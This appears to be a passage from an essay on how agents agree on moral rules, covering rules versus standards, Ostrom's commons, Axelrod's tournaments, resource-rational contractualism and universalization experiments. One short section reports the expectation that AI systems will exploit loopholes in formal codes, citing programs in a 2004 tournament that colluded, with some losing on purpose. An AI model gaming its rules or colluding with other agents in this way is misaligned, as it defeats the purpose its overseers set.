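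The model assumes that the observers cannot pool what they know. If the governments reviewed all the estimates together at the United Nations, they could enforce a threshold. A regulator that can act alone can enforce one too, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does with pollution limits. The 100-tree limit is therefore safe as long as the firm and the trust can count the stumps together, because a number works as well as a category if everyone gets the same reading.

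### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people agree on a rule or a result but disagree about why it is right. For example, people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because they value stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

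Agreeing on a reason would be harder than agreeing on a rule because a reason also applies to other cases. Someone can accept the ban on shooting eagles without taking a position on dams, but if she accepts that humans have duties to nature, she may also have to oppose a dam she wants. Sunstein also pointed out that people who lose an argument about a particular rule can keep their deeper convictions, which makes losing easier to bear. The philosopher Jacques Maritain told a story about a UNESCO committee whose members held opposed ideologies but agreed on a list of human rights, "on condition that no one asks us why".

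Simple rules suit this kind of agreement because people can apply them without going back to the reasons. Hutchins also notes that agents don't need identical codes, as long as they share a minimal set of rules.

The difficulty comes when the rule doesn't clearly cover a case. Suppose the trust supports a ban on removing trees beside the river because otters live there, and a town downstream supports it because the roots keep the water clean. A storm then knocks down twenty trees, and the firm wants to collect them. The trust objects because otters shelter under fallen trunks, but the town doesn't, since dead roots don't keep its water clean. Parties can normally settle an unclear case by asking what the rule was for, but these parties never agreed on that, so they will have to bargain again.

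### Not knowing whom a rule will favour

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people can agree on rules more easily than on particular decisions, because it is hard to predict whether a rule that applies to many cases over many years will help or hurt them. Brennan and Buchanan developed this idea in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) and called it the veil of uncertainty. People do not have to set aside anything they know, as they would behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

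Suppose people in a fishing village sometimes lose nets and others find them. A lost net is worth 20 to its owner, who has the right boat for it, and 12 to the finder. Today Ana has found Ben's net, so she wants a rule that finders keep nets, and he wants a rule that they return them. But if each expects to be the finder in half of future cases and the owner in the other half, a finders-keepers rule is worth 6 to each of them per lost net and a return rule is worth 10. Both should therefore prefer the return rule.

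A general rule helps here because it doesn't refer to Ana or Ben. Each exception makes it easier to predict who will benefit from the rule. For example, "Return all nets except those found beyond the reef" would benefit whoever usually fishes beyond the reef.

As with the two villages and their wells, the argument fails if people know which side of the rule they will usually be on. Ana would prefer finders-keepers if she expected to be the finder more than 62.5 percent of the time.

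Permanence can also make agreements harder to reach. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1998 that states bargain harder over agreements they expect to last, because a small advantage repeated for decades is worth holding out for. So even if a long-lasting rule makes the parties less sure of their interests, it can make them bargain harder for the interests they are sure of.

### Self-serving readings

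According to research that Mullen and Bauman cite, negotiators overestimate how fair their own positions are and how much others will agree with them, and they still misunderstand each other's point of view after negotiating. People also tend to think of themselves as objective. The firm and the trust could therefore each work out a fair agreement, reach different answers, and conclude that the other was acting in bad faith.

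A 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues shows how expensive this can be. Pairs of participants read the evidence from a real lawsuit over a traffic accident, in which the injured person had asked for $100,000. They then tried to negotiate a settlement, and both lost money if they failed. They also predicted what a judge would award.

When participants learned their roles before reading the evidence, those playing the injured person predicted awards about $18,600 higher than their opponents did, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterward, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle. Everyone had read the same evidence, so the disagreement came largely from how they interpreted it.

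A clear rule leaves less room for this bias. The law in the experiment left the amount of compensation open. If a table had fixed the payment for each type of injury, the participants would have had little to disagree about, though that payment might not have suited this injury.

Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder compared clear and flexible terms in an experiment published in 2011. Buyers chose between a contract with a fixed price and one with a price range, from which the buyer picked a price after learning the seller's costs. Sellers could then retaliate, at a small cost to themselves, by supplying low quality. They did so in about 6 percent of trades at a fixed price and about 25 percent of comparable trades under the flexible contract. Sellers who had seen a range apparently felt entitled to more than the buyer gave them. But costs turned out to be high in one case in five,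 and the fixed price was then too low for any trade.

In experiments reported in *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions* (2015), Laetitia Mulder, Jennifer Jordan and Floor Rink found that specific rules influenced people's choices more than general rules did, partly because specific rules left less room for rationalization.

Clear wording does not make people honest about the facts. If the firm is allowed to take only dead trees, its foresters may start labeling living ones as dead. Clear wording also does not stop people from choosing rules that favor themselves. The argument therefore works best for rules about facts that both sides can check, such as the number of stumps.

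### Pastures, fisheries and computer tournaments

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares communities that managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some successfully for centuries and others unsuccessfully. Many of the rules that lasted were easy to state and check.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than he could feed through the winter. Each family's supply of hay therefore limited its herd, and neighbours could count the cows. The official who fined violators kept half the money. The rule favoured families with more hay meadows, since they could also take more of the common grass.

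About a hundred fishers at Alanya in Turkey had fought over the best places to fish. After roughly a decade of trial and error, they adopted a rotation. They listed the usable locations, drew lots for them every September, and moved one place east each day until January, then one place west each day until May. Everybody got a turn at the best spots. Anyone who cheated would be taking another fisher's place for that day, so that fisher would notice at once and the others would know whose side to take.

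These cases fit several of the arguments for simple rules, but Ostrom did not isolate the effect of simplicity. Her eight design principles for lasting institutions include clear boundaries, monitoring and penalties that start small. Simplicity is not among them, and one principle is that rules should fit local conditions, which may take a lot of detail. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found the principles well supported. Their review is good evidence for rules that people can monitor, but only indirect evidence for short rules.

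Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments are a more controlled comparison, although the entries were strategies rather than codes. Around 1980 he invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fourteen entries and a program that chose at random played one another, and copies of themselves, for 200 rounds. The shortest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, many designed to improve on Tit for Tat, and Tit for Tat won again.

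In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod concluded, among other things, "Don't be too clever". A program called Downing estimated how the other player responded to its moves. Its initial estimate was that the other player did not respond at all, so it defected in the first two rounds. Many opponents retaliated, and Downing came tenth. A player who wants cooperation needs the other side to see that cooperation will be returned, whereas in chess it helps to be hard to predict. If a strategy is so complicated that it seems random, the other player has no reason to cooperate with it.

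Simplicity was not enough by itself. Joss was a short program that copied Tit for Tat but defected a tenth of the time when Tit for Tat would have cooperated. It came twelfth because these defections set off long runs of retaliation. Tit for Tat has a similar weakness when players make mistakes, since two copies of it can go on punishing each other for a single error. The tournaments therefore support strategies that others can understand and have a reason to cooperate with, at least when nobody misreads a move.

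### Loopholes, crude categories and unjust rules

A rule that is easy to check is also easy to get around. England introduced a tax on windows in 1696, partly because officials could count windows from the street. People bricked up windows to avoid the tax. After a reform in 1747, the tax rose sharply at ten, fifteen and twenty windows, and the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab found that unusually many houses had nine, fourteen or nineteen. The government lost revenue and people lived in darker rooms.

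Hutchins expects intelligent agents to exploit moral codes in the same way, because both humans and AI systems are very good at finding weaknesses in formal specifications. A 2004 rerun of Axelrod's tournament shows how this can happen. A team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognized one another by their opening moves. Some then deliberately lost to the others, which took the top places. The rules allowed this, although it defeated much of the competition's purpose.

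Parties can close a loophole by adding a clause, but if they keep adding clauses, eventually only specialists can use the code. They can also ban deliberate evasion in general terms, but then somebody has to judge what counts as evasion.

Categorical rules can also apply where they don't serve their purpose. Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers argued that chemical weapons would have been the better choice at Iwo Jima, but a categorical ban rules them out whether or not the advisers were right. Similarly, Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people praise others for giving to charity but pay little attention to how much good the gift does, because giving is a yes-or-no act and effectiveness is a matter of degree. If so, a clear norm can sustain a lot of giving that helps hardly anyone.

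The most serious objection is that clear rules can make oppression easier to organize. Racial hierarchy in the segregated American South relied on the "one drop" rule, under which any African ancestry made a person black, however light their skin. According to Hoffman and colleagues, this gave people a category they could enforce together. Employers discriminate against short or overweight people too, but communities have not enforced that discrimination collectively in the same way, because height and weight have no obvious dividing line.

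The same reasoning supports some of the best rules people have. People can more easily join in defending rights that belong to every human being than rights that depend on intelligence. Similarly, they can more easily defend a complete ban on torture than one with an exception for when torture would prevent more suffering than it caused. But a clear line can exclude people as well as protect them, so clarity alone is no reason to think a rule is just.

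### Rules, standards and deliberate vagueness

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "drive no faster than 50 miles an hour," from standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed." In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained the difference in terms of timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before the driver acts, while a court decides much of what a standard requires afterward.

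Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to apply. Suppose a rule costs $500 to work out and $1 for each use, while a standard costs $50 to write and $10 for each use. The rule is cheaper overall after 50 uses. This favours rules for frequent conduct such as speeding, and standards for rare and varied situations. Kaplow warned that rules aren't always simple. A tax code can contain thousands of precise rules, while a standard such as "take reasonable care" is short.

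The choice between clear, general rules and flexible standards may also favour some aims over others. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, links a preference for rules to individualism and a preference for standards to altruism. Someone who wants to pursue her own aims as far as she is allowed benefits from knowing exactly where the limit is. Someone who thinks people should share losses and look after weaker parties will want a judge to be able to ask who could have prevented the harm. If Kennedy is right, agents with different aims will disagree about how clear a code should be as well as what it should contain.

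*The Real and the Paper Deal* argues for standards in contract law. Business partners often rely on understandings they never write down. A court that wants to respect those understandings needs standards such as good faith and a duty to cooperate. The article acknowledges that this has drawbacks, since people may invent convenient memories in court, and judges and jurors may know little about the trade.

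Parties may also leave terms vague on purpose. In a 2026 commentary on Levine and colleagues' theory, Kartik Chandra and Max Kleiman-Weiner point out that treaties often use vague terms so that governments can sign now and negotiate contentious details later. Lawmakers also write vague laws because they know they cannot foresee every danger. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires an "adequate margin of safety" to allow for hazards that nobody has fully identified.

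The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" without defining "unreasonable." A precise list from 1791 would have covered houses and papers but not telephones. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to the recording of a call from a public phone booth, though in 1928 it had ruled under the same wording that tapping a telephone line was not a search. Vague terms let a code adapt, but they also give whoever interprets them a great deal of power.

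Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner contrast such terms with "smart contracts", agreements written as computer code that runs automatically. These leave little room for argument about what the terms mean, but they cannot adapt to situations their drafters did not anticipate, and such situations have led to losses of millions of dollars. Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner think the human mind may represent agreements more like programs that reason with probabilities. One such agreement might let a person act without asking when she is confident that the other party would want her to.

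That is a good arrangement between friends who know each other well, but between the firm and the trust it would bring back self-serving readings, since the firm could easily become confident that the trust would not mind losing a few more trees. They would do better to keep a fixed limit for ordinary years and leave only rare events, such as storms, to a looser standard. They should also decide in advance who will apply that standard, because after a storm each will prefer an arbitrator who favors its side.

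## How people decide when an agreed rule may be broken

The firm and the trust can appoint an arbitrator in advance, but people usually have to judge exceptions on the spot and on their own. Suppose an employee must hand in a report by five o'clock every Friday. One Friday at four his wife goes into labour, and he leaves for the hospital without finishing it. Hardly anyone would blame him, although they might if he had left early to avoid traffic. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, use a similar example and suggest that people often tell such cases apart by imagining what the supervisor would say if asked.

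Their suggestion is part of a broader theory called resource-rational contractualism, which Levine and colleagues set out in the article that drew the 2026 commentaries. "Resource-rational" means making good use of limited time, information and brainpower, and "contractualism" here covers both the Hobbesian and the Kantian traditions. On this theory, the ideal way to settle a conflict is for everyone affected to negotiate over that particular case, and moral rules are among the least demanding ways to get much the same result. Levine and colleagues therefore see rules as shortcuts to what the parties would accept, whereas Smart and Hare saw them as shortcuts to whatever does the most good overall.

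### Saving effort on the process and the terms

People can save effort both in how they reach agreement and in what they agree on. Instead of actually bargaining, they can imagine how a negotiation would go or reuse the result of an earlier one. They can also agree on a rule about actions, or on weights for how much each person's welfare counts, rather than settling each case separately. Combining the three ways of reaching agreement with the three kinds of terms gives nine methods.

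| | Really bargain | Imagine the bargain | Reuse an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One case** | Ask her for a bar | Ask yourself whether she would say yes | Take one because she said yes last week |
| **Weights on welfare** | Agree how far each of you should go to help the other | Ask yourself whether she would feel that you cared too little about her | Compare your hunger with her loss, using the weights you have settled on |
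| **Rules about actions** | Hold an office meeting about food | Ask yourself what would happen if everyone felt free to take food from desks | Follow the rule against taking food from desks |

Asking her is the most accurate method and following the rule is the cheapest.

People rarely negotiate these weights openly. Public health bodies do so when they decide how to share out scarce treatments, but friends do not tell each other "you value me at half of what you value yourself". Levine and colleagues think that people negotiate weights largely through anger, gratitude and remorse. A child who complains that her sister got more juice may care less about the juice than about whether her sister is valued more. The weights also depend on roles. A kindergarten teacher gives his pupils' needs a lot of weight at work, but he doesn't owe them the same attention while he is visiting his parents.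 Weights are useful between people who deal with each other in many different situations, such as friends or spouses, while rules are useful when the same situation keeps coming up.

### A formula for choosing a method

Someone with nine methods still has to pick one. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose choosing the method m that maximizes

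E[Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δu_N(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)], for m in M.

- **M** is the set of available methods, and **m** is one of them, such as following a rule.
- **xₘ** is the arrangement that the agent arrives at by using method m.
- **N** is the number of people or other agents affected.
- **Δuᵢ(xₘ)** is how much agent i gains from that arrangement, compared with what it would get without cooperation.
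- **C(m, xₘ)** is the cost of using the method, including the effort of thinking, storing a rule or asking people what they want.
- **E** is the expected value, meaning the average over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. It is there because the agent is unsure what the others want.

The product of the gains is the quantity that the Nash bargaining solution maximizes.

Suppose a storm has knocked down some trees, and the firm wonders whether it may collect them. To use invented numbers, the firm and the trust each gain 3 if the firm follows the existing rule and leaves the trees alone. If they negotiated, they would find an arrangement worth 5 to the firm and 4 to the trust. If the firm only imagined the negotiation, it would have a 75 percent chance of finding that arrangement and a 25 percent chance of choosing one that gives the trust nothing.

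| Method | Expected product | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow the rule** | 9 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| **Imagine the bargain** | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| **Negotiate** | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The firm should imagine the bargain rather than negotiate it. If each party's gains were twice as large, the products of those gains would be four times as large, and negotiating would score higher, 72 to 58. A costlier method is worth using when its information raises the expected product by more than the extra cost.

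Unlike Nash's own solution, the formula can favour a different method when one party's utilities are rescaled. If the trust multiplies its utilities by three, its preferences stay the same, but the products become 27, 45 and 60. With costs unchanged, negotiating now wins by 52 to 43. The parties therefore need a common scale after all. They could subtract the cost from the logarithm of the product, because rescaling would then add the same amount to every method's score. But any chance that somebody gains nothing would make the expected score minus infinity, which would rule out imagining the bargain. Also, two losses multiply to a positive number, so the agent must first discard arrangements that leave anyone worse off. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way of making their idea precise, and someone could probably repair it.

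It is harder to see how anybody would use it. If the firm already knew that negotiating would lead to gains of 5 and 4, it would have little need to negotiate. Similarly, a person can't tell whether a rule gives the wrong answer in some case without working out the right one, and by then the rule has saved her no effort. In the blue-house study described below, Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this problem has no simple solution, and suggest that people may take an unusual situation as a cue to think harder. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) also questions whether computational capacity alone determines which method people use, since stored habits keep their influence and people have preferences about how to judge.

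### Painting the neighbour's house blue

Virtual bargaining means working out what the affected parties would agree to if they could talk. A doctor does something similar when she operates on an unconscious crash victim, presuming he would consent. To study virtual bargaining, Levine and her colleagues invented a case so strange that nobody could have a ready-made answer. A rich stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint his neighbour's house blue. The neighbour is on holiday and can't be reached for a week, and the stranger wants an answer today.

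Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 48 people about this case in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*. The most popular answer was that Hank should accept and give the neighbour some of the money. Many suggested half, and many others suggested $5,000, perhaps to cover repainting. Another group read that painters had painted the neighbour's house blue by mistake and that Hank had separately received $1 million. People in this group also often wanted Hank to give the neighbour something, but hardly anyone suggested half. Those who suggested half in the first group seem to have done so because Hank could not earn the money without using the neighbour's house.

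The main experiment in the 2024 paper left out the holiday and varied the offer and the damage. The researchers divided 360 online participants into six groups of 60. Five groups read about offers ranging from $100 to $1 million, and in the sixth the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son. Every participant judged ten kinds of damage, from painting the neighbour's mailbox to demolishing his house, and then said how much Hank would owe the neighbour. Another 100 people estimated how much an owner would want to be paid to agree to each kind of damage.

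The researchers compared virtual bargaining with several rival explanations:

| Explanation | Does a larger offer make it more acceptable? | Does worse damage make it less acceptable? | What should Hank pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict property rule** | No | No | No prediction |
| **Property rule with degrees** | No | Yes | No prediction |
| **Greatest total benefit** | Yes | Yes | Any amount, or half if extra money matters less to the richer man |
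| **Hank's own preferences, including some concern for his neighbour** | Yes | Yes | Enough to cover the damage |
| **Virtual bargaining** | Yes | Yes | Enough to cover the damage, or half |

Approval rose with the size of the offer and fell with the amount an owner would demand. In a regression on the log odds of approval, the coefficients were 0.136 for the logarithm of the offer and −0.212 for the logarithm of the demand, both highly significant. The payments people thought Hank should make clustered around half of the money and, when the offer was large enough to cover the damage, around the cost of the damage. When it was too small, many people thought Hank should hand over all the money. Levine and colleagues had earlier fitted a slightly different model to an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and reported a correlation of 0.935.

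That is a close fit, but the model was fitted to average answers, and participants were deeply divided. About 60 percent of those in the 2024 paper rejected every case they saw, regardless of the size of the offer or the damage. The other 123 responded to both. The people who always refused may have been following the property rule, or they may have pictured a neighbour who would be furious whatever Hank paid him. Levine and colleagues suggest telling them that the neighbour would be happy with the money, which should change their minds only if they had been imagining his reaction. Most people were willing to break the rule when Hank's son's life was at stake.

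A mixture of concern for the total benefit and concern for the neighbour could also have produced these payments, so a further experiment with 163 participants tested both motives. Hank now picks a stranger called Steve from the phone book and has to decide whether to paint Steve's house. He has also read about Carol, whose home some painters had repainted by mistake. Anyone seeking the greatest total benefit should want Hank to take the money and give it to charity, but only 1.8 percent chose this. If Hank acted only out of concern for others, he would have as much reason to help Carol as Steve, but 42.3 percent said he should pay Steve alone, and nobody said he should pay only Carol. Another 41.7 percent said he should refuse the offer.

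The last pair of experiments returned to the absent neighbour and varied how reasonable he was. Some participants read that he was reasonable and would probably agree, especially if it left him better off. Others read that he was unreasonable and would probably refuse even if he thought it would leave him better off. The difference was borderline in the first experiment, which had 145 participants, but in a repetition with 582, participants were clearly more likely to recommend sharing the money with the reasonable neighbour. Scanlon's test would discount an unreasonable objection, but these participants seem to have given it some weight, perhaps because it was the neighbour's house.

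I think these experiments are good evidence that people care about what the affected person would accept, but weaker evidence that people imagine a negotiation. The participants had practically been told whether the neighbour would agree, so they did not need to work through offers and counteroffers. In an exercise with 24 people, Levine and colleagues asked for explanations in the participants' own words. About three quarters thought Hank should accept, and 61 percent of those brought up paying the neighbour unprompted. But only 43 percent of participants thought there was an ethical way to accept, and one wrote, "It's not ethical but who cares it's a million dollars".

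Imagined consent is also easy to abuse. Levine and colleagues give the example of someone who tells himself that his neighbour won't mind bleach being spilled on his lawn because he never liked it anyway. Even an honest person can guess wrongly. Hank has some excuse for imagining consent because he cannot reach his neighbour, but the firm can telephone the trust. A binding rule should require the parties to ask for consent when they can.

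### What if everyone felt free to do that?

A person can imagine a conversation with one neighbour but not with everybody who uses a lake. For larger groups, people can test an action by universalization, which means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it.

The best-known version is Immanuel Kant's, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant asks whether a person could will that the principle behind her action become a universal law. He imagines a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he never will. If everyone in need made false promises, nobody would believe them, and the man could not get his loan. Kant also considers someone who never helps others. A world of such people could exist, but he could not want to live in it, since he will sometimes need help.

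Hutchins considers an action good when a group's members would generally do better if all of them were free to take it. This test is also a form of universalization. It is closer to Gert's question about publicly allowed violations than to Kant's test, because it depends on the consequences for everyone rather than on whether the agent's plan defeats itself.

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested whether ordinary people judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone felt *free* to do it. They didn't ask what would happen if everyone actually did it, because that question gives absurd results. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, yet it isn't wrong to be a dentist, since everyone already feels free to become one and few people want to.

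What matters, then, is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, which the researchers call nᵢ. They write U(n) for the total utility when n people act, and model the probability that someone finds the action acceptable as

1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β)).

Here e is about 2.718, τ sets how strongly the difference in utility affects the judgment, and β is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. If τ is 1 and β is 0, the probability is about 12 percent when universal freedom would leave the group 2 units worse off than if nobody acted, and about 73 percent when it would leave the group 1 unit better off.

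The experiments used cases where an action is harmless if one person does it but disastrous if many do. In the main story, 20 people on holiday fish in a lake, and a powerful new hook comes on the market. If fewer than three people use it, there is no harm, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. One of the 20, John, wants to use it. In one version, none of the others is interested, while in another, all 19 would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows that he will be the only one using the hook, so his using it will do no harm.

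The roughly 600 participants nevertheless judged the two versions differently. When nobody else wanted to use the hook, 76 percent thought John could use it, compared with 44 percent when everyone wanted to. Participants might have been responding to signs that the others disapproved, so the researchers ran another version in which all the others kept to traditional fishing out of personal commitment. In that version, 51 percent approved of John's using a hook when too many hooks would destroy the fish, and 93 percent approved when any number was safe.

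A third experiment separated Kant's question from Hutchins's. John now runs a tour boat and can raise his profits with a new engine oil. If everyone on the lake used the oil, it would kill the fish, but that would not hurt his business, so his plan does not defeat itself. Of those asked, 90 percent thought he could still achieve his goal. Approval of his using the oil still fell, from 71 percent when the fishers had no interest in it to 42 percent when they all did. People were thinking about everyone who used the lake, as Hutchins does.

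However, only a minority clearly reasoned this way. When 350 participants each judged several versions with different numbers of interested people, 55 percent approved every time and 18 percent disapproved every time. The other 27 percent mostly changed their answer around the number of hooks that would do harm, as the model predicts.

Children aged four to eleven showed weaker signs of universalization. They heard about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. In one version of the story no other child wants a stone, and in the other every child does. Of the 180 children who judged both versions, 26 allowed him to take the stone only when nobody else wanted one, 11 did the reverse, and the rest gave the same answer both times.

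### Which action is everyone doing?

John's case also shows how much the description of the action matters. Suppose all 20 people want the new hook and each feels free to follow the same rule.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Anyone may use the hook** | All 20 use it and the fish die out | Forbidden |
| **Anyone may use the hook if nobody else is using it** | One person uses it | Allowed |
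| **Anyone called John may use the hook** | One person uses it | Allowed |
| **Two people chosen by lot each summer may use the hook** | Two people use it | Allowed |

John can get the verdict he wants by choosing his description carefully. Levine and colleagues recognize this problem and compare it to the general difficulty of inferring a rule from a single example.

John could follow Gert and describe his action using only morally relevant features. This excludes his name, but he still has to decide whether it is relevant that nobody else is using the hook. A rule that allows someone to use the hook only if nobody else does keeps the fish alive, but whoever starts first gets all the benefit and the people who held back get none. The lottery gives everyone an equal chance. Universalization does not distinguish between these rules if only the total result counts. To choose between them, John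 would have to ask which rule the other 19 would accept, which again means imagining a bargain.

Imagined bargains have a similar difficulty. Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner's *Contractualist moral cognition needs a legalese-of-thought* argues that contractualist theory lacks an account of how people represent a contract in their minds. If your colleague would let you take a granola bar today, it isn't clear whether that imagined agreement also covers taking one tomorrow or telling the rest of the office. Written agreements reduce this uncertainty by naming their exceptions, as the firm and the trust could do for firebreaks.

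### Wanting different things from everyone

Universalization also has a problem when agents have different objectives, because they can sincerely give contradictory answers about what they could will as a universal law. The trader would be pleased if everyone felt free to clear forests, but the conservationist would be horrified.

The agents cannot decide by adding up everyone's utility, because they have no common scale and each could change the total by rescaling its own numbers. Giving each agent a veto would block both options, because the conservationist would veto the freedom to clear forests and the trader would veto a ban on clearing them.

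The universalization test works better where agents need the same things whatever their objectives, such as safety and secure property. They can then agree on rules against killing, theft and fraud. For the rest of the code, agents can use the test to work out what each rule would lead to, but they still have to bargain over which result to accept.

The fishing experiments mostly avoid this difficulty because nearly everyone on the lake wants fish. The tour-boat story comes closer to raising it, but it sets one man's profits against the livelihoods of all the fishers. A harder test would have ten people who fish and ten who run tour boats. It might also help show whether people who universalize add up the benefits or imagine what everyone would agree to, a question Levine and colleagues leave open.

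### When people reopen a rule

According to Levine and colleagues, people will put more effort into a moral judgment, and may renegotiate a rule, under three conditions:

- **Novelty**: the situation is unlike those the rule was made for, so its usual answer is less likely to be what the parties would agree to.
- **High stakes**: a wrong answer would be costly, so it is worth paying for a more accurate method.
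- **Personal advantage**: someone suspects that they would do better by negotiating than by keeping to the rule.

The early months of the COVID pandemic fit the prediction about novelty. People first adopted sweeping rules, such as wearing a mask at all times. Over the following months, they made exceptions for small groups of friends, walks outdoors and sipping water on a plane. The threat to Hank's son fits the prediction about high stakes, but it shows only that people were more willing to break the rule. They may have needed hardly any thought to see that a life matters more than a mailbox.

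The formula accounts for novelty, which lowers the expected product from following the rule, and for high stakes, which make all the gains larger. It does not account for personal advantage, because an agent using it would choose the method that serves the parties jointly, even if another would increase its own share. The prediction that people favour renegotiation when they would gain from it is probably still correct, because people do behave this way. Requests to reopen a rule will therefore often come from someone with a motive to exaggerate how unusual the case is. For example, the firm will be quicker to notice that a storm or drought was exceptional when it would gain from reopening the rule.

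Making exceptions for new or high-stakes cases can also conflict with the reasons for having a binding rule. When more is at stake, a mistaken exception does more harm and the other parties have more reason to want the rule kept. A good code might require people to consult one another before breaking its most important rules but let them use their own judgment about minor ones.

People also need some idea of what a rule is for. Levine and colleagues give the example of a coffee shop queue, which exists to share out the waiting fairly. A customer who received the wrong drink may go back to the front because they have already waited, but one who is merely in a hurry may not, even if skipping ahead would help both equally. Levine and colleagues predict that people can infer a rule's purpose by asking why anyone would have agreed to it. This should work well for queues, but less well where the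 parties accepted a rule for different reasons, as the trust and the town did with the trees beside the river.

### Four objections from 2026

Levine and colleagues replied to the commentaries in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*. They used the criticisms to revise the theory and grouped their responses into possible extensions, challenges and wider applications. Their original article also at least partly answers each of the following objections.

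One commentary accepts that moral thinking is contractualist but denies that people reach moral judgments by simulating a negotiation. Jean-Baptiste André and colleagues had already argued that evolution instead gave people moral intuitions that tend to match bargaining solutions. If so, someone could feel that the neighbour deserves half without working it out, much as people catch a ball without solving equations. Levine and colleagues answer that evolution is slow and its products are rigid, whereas people can judge situations nobody has met before. They also do not claim that people always simulate a negotiation, because their theory includes stored rules and precedents.

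The blue-house results fit either account, because an evolved sense of fairness could be flexible enough to cover mysterious strangers. Researchers could separate the two by studying how people reach their answers. If people simulate a negotiation, they should take longer and make more mistakes when the other person's wishes are hard to imagine, and a distracting task should disrupt their judgments more than it disrupts rule-following.

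**Bargained results may not seem moral.** Malter and Metcalfe's finding that most people condemned a "rational" outcome is hard to explain if moral judgments approximate bargains. Levine and colleagues had conceded that their theory does not explain why people object to exploitation. They suggest people may be imagining a society-wide agreement on rules, in which anyone may turn out to be strong or weak, rather than a bargain between the two parties in front of them. This would explain a preference for equal treatment. But if the theory allows either kind of bargain, it can explain almost any answer unless it also predicts which kind people will imagine in a given case.

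**Rules may approximate the general good.** In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue that other moral theories can be combined in the same way with the idea that people have limited mental resources. One candidate is global consequentialism, which judges acts, rules and motives by how much good they do. Using it would mean replacing the product of the gains in the formula with their sum. Levine and colleagues accept that much of their account would still hold if people were approximating a different moral theory, so the idea that people economize on thought does not support contractualism in particular.

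The case for contractualism has to rest on the kinds of rules people hold. Levine and colleagues point to property and promises. People respect property even when taking something from its owner would do more good. On their view, Tom must keep his promise to help Maya move house, even if he could do slightly more good at the food bank, unless she releases him or would release him if he could reach her. The participants who wanted Hank to pay Steve and not a charity reasoned similarly.

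A consequentialist can reply that secure property and reliable promises do the most good in the long run. Lloyd also thinks that Levine and colleagues overstate how many judgments rival theories cannot explain. To decide between contractualism and consequentialism, researchers would need to test people's judgments of rules that do more good in total over many cases but reliably leave some people worse off. Contractualism explains these judgments better if people reject such rules because of those who lose, and consequentialism does if people accept them. The existing experiments on Hank and his neighbour concern single acts, so they cannot show which theory is the better explanation.

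**People also choose whom to deal with.** Kuhlmeier and Dunfield, in *The third axis*, argue that the theory starts too late, because a contract is of little use until someone has found a reliable partner. Levine and colleagues do note that people may treat others better than a bargain requires to gain a reputation as good partners, and that someone with many other possible friends can expect better treatment. But the theory's two dimensions cover only how people reach an agreement and what is in it.

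The theory seems able to fill this gap, which would help with the question of when to allow exceptions. A trust that has dealt with an honest firm for ten years might let the firm clear storm damage before reporting it. The trust would be foolish to give the same freedom to a firm it had caught labelling healthy trees as dead.

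## Tests with artificial agents

Researchers cannot control what human participants want or imagine. In a simulation, they can choose each agent's objective, run the same group again under a different code, and measure the results. They can also try bad codes without hurting anyone. A simulation can show whether one code leads to more fish or fewer fights than another, but not whether those are the right outcomes to measure.

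### Laws for robots and contracts for games

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Yoav Shoham, Moshe Tennenholtz and Yoram Moses worked on "social laws" for machines, rules that function like a moral code for robots. Robots that share a building could have a central controller plan every move, or they could negotiate whenever they got in each other's way. Social laws such as traffic rules, set in advance, avoid much of this planning and negotiation.

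The early work assumed that robots would obey whatever law their designer gave them. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) examines which laws agents would still follow if they had different designers. It assumes cautious agents, who judge each action by the worst result it could have while the other agent obeys the law. Under a stable law, no forbidden action looks better than the allowed ones by this test.

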